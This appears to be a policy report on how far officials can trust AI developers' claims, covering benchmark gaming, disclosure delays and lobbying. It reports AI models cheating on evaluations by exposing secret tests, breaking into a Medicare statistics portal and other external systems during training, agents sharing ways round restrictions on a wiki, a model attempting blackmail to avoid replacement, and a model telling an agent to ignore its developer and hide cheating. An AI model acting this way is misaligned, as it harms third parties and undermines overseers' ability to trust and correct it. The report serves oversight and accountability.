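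A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right about luck. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company entered 27 identical copies and their errors were independent, the luckiest would on average score about 22 points too high, or two standard errors. More votes would shrink the errors, and a standard error of about five points would produce Arena's figure for 50 versions.

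Luck also matters less when the versions really differ, because the best one stays ahead however many people vote. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find that version. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's reply did not address the incentive this gives developers to game the ranking. The winning version is the one Arena's users like best, which may not be the most capable or the safest.

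Developers can also train for the test, because Arena's contests supply them with users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticizes and Arena was defending its own product.

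If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, also limits the leaderboard to generally available models, which matters because the tested version is not always the one customers get. Critics had accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

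### One model, two scores on the same day

The software around a model can change its score more than the model's own settings do. This software, called a harness, passes the task to the model, gives it tools and manages its memory. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the foundation ARC Prize published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

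ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores better by using fewer moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

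| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its own best score on the standard harness by 34 points, and at lower cost.

OpenAI had already argued for settings like these in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which reported that retaining reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so it thought the generic harness understated what the model could do for customers. ARC Prize thinks a shared, minimal interface gives a fairer comparison between companies, and that a future AI with general human-level ability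 should be able to cope with it.

Both arguments seem right to me, but they answer different questions.

The higher score is the better guide to what a customer or criminal could do with Astra, but officials can only tell how far Astra is ahead of another model if both were tested with the same harness.

Much of the early coverage, including TNW's by its own acknowledgment, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol. Harnesses can also change how companies rank. Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra's near-perfect score does not show that it was the only model capable of one.

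Extra attempts raise scores too. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two FrontierMath runs, but eight different problems across both. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding test, 77.2% from single runs and another from picking the best of several attempts. Even for the single-run score, Anthropic added an instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times". Anthropic disclosed all this, so a careful reader could allow for it.

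### When a model cheats on the test

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that found Sol cheating unusually often, could not settle on a score for it. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

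METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It also noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate.

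METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said it understood the review to be about confidential information and had changed no conclusions because of it. But it warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

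### Scores that move after publication

TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Sol's score on a hacking test doubled because OpenAI had substituted a result from a reasoning level that it does not sell.

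Some of the edits helped competitors. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and he suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is meaningful.

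Independent rankings can change just as quickly. At launch, Astra scored the same as Sol on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the index, which put Astra four points ahead of Sol but still behind Fable 5.1. After another revision a few days later, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The tests in the index had changed, so an official who saw only one of these results could have concluded either that Astra was no advance or that it was joint leader.

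### Measuring how much research Claude does

Governments especially want to know whether AI is speeding up its own development, and they depend almost entirely on developers' reports to find out. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

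A model can read far more project records than a panel of people. But it may misjudge work in ways that favour Claude. For example, if a researcher suggests an idea in conversation and Claude writes it up, the records may credit Claude with the idea. As Claude did more of the writing, this error would grow and look like progress. Anthropic could test for it by having outside researchers interview staff about a random sample of projects, then rate the projects without seeing the model's ratings.

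Anthropic had earlier assessed its own research automation in a risk report of February 2026, but METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging such things accurately. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR had also objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but dropped that objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

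Counting code is simpler but less informative. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code Claude produces. If review is the bottleneck, Claude could write even more code without speeding up research much. Anthropic published the 80% figure alongside a call for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide, so it wasn't only a sales pitch, though investors may have taken it as one.

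### How much sponsors bias drug trials

Medical researchers have measured what happens when companies pay for tests of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

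Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Companies might simply test better drugs or compare them with worse ones, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved.

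Most of the effect came from unfavourable trials that were never published. The effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. According to the James Lind Library, researchers used regulators' files to help expose the missing results, comparing what companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration with what appeared in journals.

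The private versions on Chatbot Arena resemble those unpublished trials, and advance registration would probably help with both. But officials shouldn't discount AI scores by 27% or 49%, because the bias in AI could be larger. A developer can change the model's version, harness and number of attempts, while a drug is the same molecule in every trial. Many AI tests also lack the agreed outcomes and registration that limit a drug company's choices.

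On the other hand, outsiders can correct an AI score much faster than a drug trial result, and at lower cost. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, while ARC Prize's best run of Astra on the standard harness cost about $26,000. The direction of the bias also varies in AI, because a developer may want its model to look safe or dangerous, whereas a drug company never wants its product to look dangerous.

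### Claims without a score

Developers also make many claims that no benchmark covers. American law sets some limits on claims made to investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which it accused of advertising AI capabilities they did not have. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contractors did the work by hand and that the real automation rate was effectively zero.

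These cases depended on fairly simple facts about whether a product used AI as advertised. It is much harder to prove that a company lied when it called its model the most capable in the world, or predicted that the next one would transform science. The law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts include suitable warnings. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had more legal reason to be careful about forecasts in its prospectus than it will in later statements to shareholders.

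A claim can also mislead about who deserves the credit. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both statements could be true, since "helped" covers anything from tidying up a result to having the decisive idea. An outsider would need the group's earlier notes and a full record of what it told Claude to judge how much the model contributed. A benchmark can't show this, yet officials may care more about whether AI can make discoveries than about any test score.

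### Was the warning about Mythos marketing?

Critics often say that AI companies advertise their products by warning about them, because a model too dangerous to release sounds very capable. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be an example. In April 2026, Anthropic said that the model would "reshape cybersecurity" and that the company did not plan to release it publicly, so most outsiders could not check the claim.

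The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell models, ran its own tests. Its results from April and May 2026 supported much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos's hacking ability. METR's results on general software tasks are consistent with this. Sol came out more than two months after Mythos, but its time horizon was shorter under the usual rule on cheating, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

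So Anthropic had not made up the danger to attract attention, though it may have welcomed the attention, since a true warning can also be good advertising. Withholding the model meant giving up sales, which counts against a purely commercial motive, but a company can recover that money later if its reputation brings in customers. Capability tests can't show what Anthropic intended. They also don't show how much damage Mythos would do to organizations with competent defenders, which is closer to what officials need to know.

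Officials can act on the warning without resolving the question of motive, as long as somebody independent has tested the model.

### What outside tests could settle

Outside testers did best when they could run the model themselves and agree on what counted as success. They confirmed much of the claim about Mythos and found that Astra really was a large advance over Sol on ARC-AGI-3. They also corrected the impression that the version of o3 released to customers would solve a quarter of FrontierMath.

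METR had access to Sol but could not measure its time horizon because the model cheated too much on METR's tasks. No outside test has established how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads or what Claude contributed to the enzyme discovery. The evidence on both questions is in project records and conversations, most of which only Anthropic and its collaborators can see.

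## What companies keep to themselves

A developer's internal records show what its unreleased models can do, what has gone wrong in training, which studies came out badly and what worries the staff. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, but when a developer withholds something, officials often can't tell whether it has a good reason.

One case from 2026 is unusually well documented because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament.

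### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them, and it got into non-public parts of a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the statement, which also describes activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

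The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach in Australian time, and had known about it for at least 29 of those days.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". This is plausible, since the company had billions of training and evaluation runs to review, but it could have sent a short warning first. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, more or less conceded this to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to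 The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. It described a "security vulnerability" and said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless the two documents use the word differently, OpenAI's first account, which followed four weeks of checking, was wrong. A briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September made the same claim about credentials as the email and called the incident "low impact".

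The government was also slow, and was responsible for part of the public's wait to learn of the breach. Nearly 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia dealt with the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

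### Who reported the incidents of 2026

The table compares the Medicare breach with five other cases. The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases involved Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers. DseWiki is a publicly editable German-language site for programmers. Dashes mark dates missing from the press coverage.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party or government heard | Who made it public |
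|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** models breached three organizations | From April | By late July | — | Anthropic, 30 July |
| **Google:** Gemini breached three companies | May | July | Google told the companies and US authorities, dates — | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September |
| **OpenAI:** agents took over DseWiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | — | Reuters and outside researchers, 4 September |
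| **OpenAI:** Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| **OpenAI:** agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role later that month |
| **Meta:** incident during testing by Irregular | — | Late July, by Irregular's account | — | Meta, August |

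Only Anthropic and Meta seem to have announced their own incidents before anyone else did.

A long delay doesn't always mean a company was hiding something. OpenAI took until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company had also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Those failures suggest poor monitoring, which may be just as bad for officials as concealment, since a company can't warn them about something it hasn't noticed.

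Google's delay is harder to explain by weak monitoring. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. Google told AFP that it had detected the incidents itself that month, according to *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* (The Brussels Times). Anthropic published its incidents on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest breach but probably soon after learning of it. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of them and between 110 and 140 days after they happened.

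Google said it saw no need for public disclosure because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it recognized a real company, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Anthropic's incidents would have been harder to dismiss, since Anadolu Agency reported that one of its models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Google also says it notified federal authorities. If it did so promptly, the US government knew during those seven weeks when the public did not.

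The dates alone can't establish motive, because four weeks of silence could mean that lawyers were stalling or that engineers were checking logs. Passing up an easy chance to tell someone is more revealing. OpenAI had staff in Australia but used the public mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may or may not have known about the breach by then. At the least, informing Australia does not seem to have been a high priority.

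The table also leaves out any incident that a company has kept hidden, so typical delays could be longer than those listed. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and may find more incidents.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Security is often the best reason to stay silent. The flaw in the Medicare portal let a user run instructions on the server without a password, and the portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September, so announcing the flaw before then would have helped attackers. That risk was a reason to keep the flaw from the public, but not from Services Australia, which could have taken the portal down a month earlier. Developers can make a similar case for withholding a jailbreak that still works, provided they tell the people who need to defend against it.

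Legal liability gives companies a self-interested reason to withhold information. Australia's deputy prime minister said the Medicare incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the government set up a task force to look into it. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company not to volunteer information about such an incident.

Lawyers may also discourage a company from finding out more. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get round the company's restrictions. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at activity of this kind but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.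 If a company never investigates, it has nothing to disclose, so officials can learn little from its silence.

Bad news can also hurt sales. The DseWiki story came out the day after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the story published later, though that doesn't show that it acted on that reason. Companies may overestimate the damage. Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading on the day Google confirmed the Gemini breaches. Customers and investors might react more strongly to a smaller company or a more harmful incident.

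A full account of a training incident could also reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as which tasks, tools and rewards the developer uses. This is a fair reason to leave out some details, but it would rarely justify hiding that the incident took place.

Companies also decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the DseWiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Google said its breaches were not a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), since Gemini's safety training had helped it to stop. Both judgements can be disputed, but the companies made them privately, so outsiders could not challenge them until the press found out.

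An older case shows why governments might want to make this judgement themselves. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the forum held no customer data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, argued that the company's security left it open to worse intrusions by foreign states. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information. He called the dismissal political, and OpenAI says it had nothing to do with his criticism.

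If a hacker sees no customer data, a company can reasonably decide not to notify customers, but a foreign government might still benefit from what the hacker read. Officials who fear that a rival is catching up would want to know about stolen AI research. In this case they depended on OpenAI to tell them, and the company decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

### Transparency scores and late system cards

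Incidents happen irregularly, so researchers have also tried to measure how much companies disclose routinely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 indicators, each of which records whether the company publishes a particular fact. The indicators cover how the company built its model (including the data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. The researchers work from public documents and information companies choose to supply.

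In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. But the researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the drop doesn't mean that the same companies became 18 points less open. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

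IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of the information the index covers and stay in business. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it may have fewer secrets that rivals want. The index also doesn't verify the information that companies get credit for publishing. Officials could use the index to see which subjects a company avoids, but a high score doesn't mean that the company's models are safe.

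A system card is most useful before people start to rely on a model, but in 2025 several came out weeks after the model's release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

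OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a weaker model probably adds little danger. But the developer decides which models are weak enough to release without a card, and the card is where an outsider would look for evidence of that weakness. Google's argument is less convincing, because calling a model experimental does little to protect the public if people can already use it.

### Models that stay inside the company

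Even system cards published on time usually leave out models that a developer uses but hasn't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company spent much of that time testing the model and making it safer, so a long gap can be a sign of care. The gap also meant that for about seven months most officials had an outdated idea of what AI could do.

Developers talk about unreleased models when the news is good. OpenAI announced o3's maths results about four months before customers could use the model. In July 2025 it said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release a model with that level of ability for many months.

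Such announcements don't cover models like the one that breached the Medicare portal. OpenAI ran that model without the full safeguards of its public products and never meant to release it, so a system card published at release would never have covered it. The American executive order of June 2026 wouldn't have covered it either, because the order applies only to models meant for general release. Australian officials had to deal with the model only because it had already broken into one of their websites.

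A company that uses an unreleased model to do much of its research may also advance faster than its public products suggest. A government that judges its own country's progress by released models would then underestimate that progress, and could think its lead over a foreign rival is smaller than it is. It could underestimate the rival in the same way, since foreign developers have unreleased models too.

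### What staff can say

Employees could tell governments about much of this, but for years OpenAI made doing so expensive for those who left. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

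Altman said that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. The documents don't prove that he had read the clauses, but they show that the threat was written into OpenAI's legal papers, not improvised by a manager.

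OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other agreements could discourage staff from going to regulators. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year, and legislators have since passed some whistleblower protections.

Former staff seem to speak more freely now. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, several other former AI employees spoke publicly about their own resignations. Current employees may still feel less safe doing so. The people who told Reuters about the DseWiki inquiry did so anonymously, which also makes their account harder to check.

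### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Companies can also decline to publish research they have paid for. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release work on the economic harm AI might cause. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

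After the departures, Kwon told staff in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. He argued that people expected the company to take responsibility for the results of putting AI into the world. An OpenAI spokesman told Wired that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its research. He said the team's work was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

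Outsiders can't settle this without knowing which studies the team started and what happened to them. OpenAI's published work is mixed evidence. In September 2025 it released GDPval, which tested models on tasks from 44 occupations and found that the best ones were approaching the quality of experts' work. That result could worry workers about their jobs, but it could also persuade businesses to buy OpenAI's products. A study that found widespread job losses without a matching gain in productivity would be a better test of OpenAI's willingness to publish bad news.

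The dispute matters to governments because OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use its product. Independent economists can survey workers or analyse payroll records, but they can't easily get the same information. If the company publishes mainly the favourable findings, officials could prepare too little for unemployment and overestimate how much the economy will gain from moving faster on AI.

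### Bad news that companies published themselves

Developers have sometimes published findings that made them look bad. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, described a staged test in which the model received information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when its replacement shared its values. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which implied more than a million people. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and presented the figure alongside improvements to its model, but few people outside the company could have produced it.

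On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, along with new rules for disclosing more. In one case a model invented earnings figures for a California county after failing to find the real ones. In another, CNA reports, an unreleased model wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI and hide its cheating. The new rules cover incidents that did no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also set deadlines of six business days for reports that are ready and 12 for those that need a minor investigation.

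These deadlines are much shorter than the actual reporting delays. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express, OpenAI had known about the most recent of the dated cases for 38 days, another for 69, and at least three for 114. The earliest incident dated from October 2025.

OpenAI may also have been prompted to release these reports. They came 12 days after the DseWiki story, and CNA notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others reported them. Still, the press had not forced OpenAI to reveal these six cases, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that no common industry standard required it to.

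OpenAI's six reports left out the Medicare breach, although the company had known about it for at least five weeks. There was a decent reason to wait, since Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the day before and was still investigating. But the reports would have misled anyone who used them to judge how badly OpenAI's models had behaved. OpenAI did warn that they were not a full account and did not show the range or severity of what it knew.

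OpenAI also said the reports did not show how often its models misbehave. To work that out, officials would need to know how many runs the company reviewed, how it searched them, and how many incidents it found.

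## How company views reach officials

The information developers choose to share reaches officials mostly through lobbyists, witnesses, advisers, new colleagues and sales staff. American records often show who met whom but seldom what they said, and it is even harder to prove that a meeting changed an official's decision.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in the United States. The table shows the most common answers, with donations included for comparison.

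| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| **Information management** | Withholding some facts and promoting others | 9 |
| **Status** | Officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
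| **Media capture** | Influence over press coverage | 7 |
| **Donations and gifts** | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |

Only two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff. The rest were with researchers, funders, think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European or British. The interviewers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The counts therefore reflect what informed outsiders noticed, not how often each channel changed a policy. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, that is, turned it to their own benefit at the public's expense. They worried more about weak rules than about rules designed to keep out competitors.

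In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. They did not try to measure how much capture takes place, and a count based on news articles would miss whatever journalists never heard about.

### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* reports that from July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group. The companies' own figures total $5.79 million,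 and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

Going by the earlier figures in Quartz (2026), Anthropic spent more than $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Meta spent more than that in a single quarter, $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

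Lobbyists bring officials arguments, technical briefings and suggested wording for bills. Officials can check the wording, but they have to take claims about unreleased models largely on trust. In return, the company gets early warning of new rules and a chance to change them before the public sees a draft. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, who would take a refusal as a snub.

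Public filings name the subjects a company lobbied on but not necessarily its position on them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that spending alone does not show that any decision changed. Anthropic's lobbyists met Commerce Department officials between April and June 2026 and lobbied on export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the same quarter, the department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and then withdrew them. An outsider can't tell from this whether the meetings concerned Fable 5 or helped get the controls withdrawn.

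Written comments on proposed rules are easier to check, because agencies generally publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

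Businesses cited fewer sources per page than every other group except individuals, so they gave regulators less evidence that could be checked. This is odd if companies know the most about AI. They may save their best evidence for private meetings, or they may have little that they want to publish. The study also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, so it could understate what businesses supplied.

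Even a comment that an agency cites may have had no effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which, about two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Citing a comment they reject helps agencies show a court that they considered the objection.

### Election spending

Politicians learn very little about AI from campaign spending, but they do learn how politically damaging a position on AI might become. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. The figures below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

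| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| **Backers include** | Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
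| **Spent on Alex Bores's primary** | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the election regulator. The network also has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because such a gift can free other money for campaigning.

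Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The race of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, is a better test. He lost his primary in June, but the network supporting him outspent the one opposing him by nearly two to one, so money alone can't explain the loss. Other politicians may still have taken his defeat as a warning.

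Some of the money failed to buy agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group's biggest general-election bet was on a Senate candidate who lost.

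A donor who only wants to stop a bill needs fewer senators than one who wants to pass it. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 friendly or nervous senators can block one. When a bill fails without a vote, outsiders can rarely tell whether the cause was money, voters or ordinary inertia.

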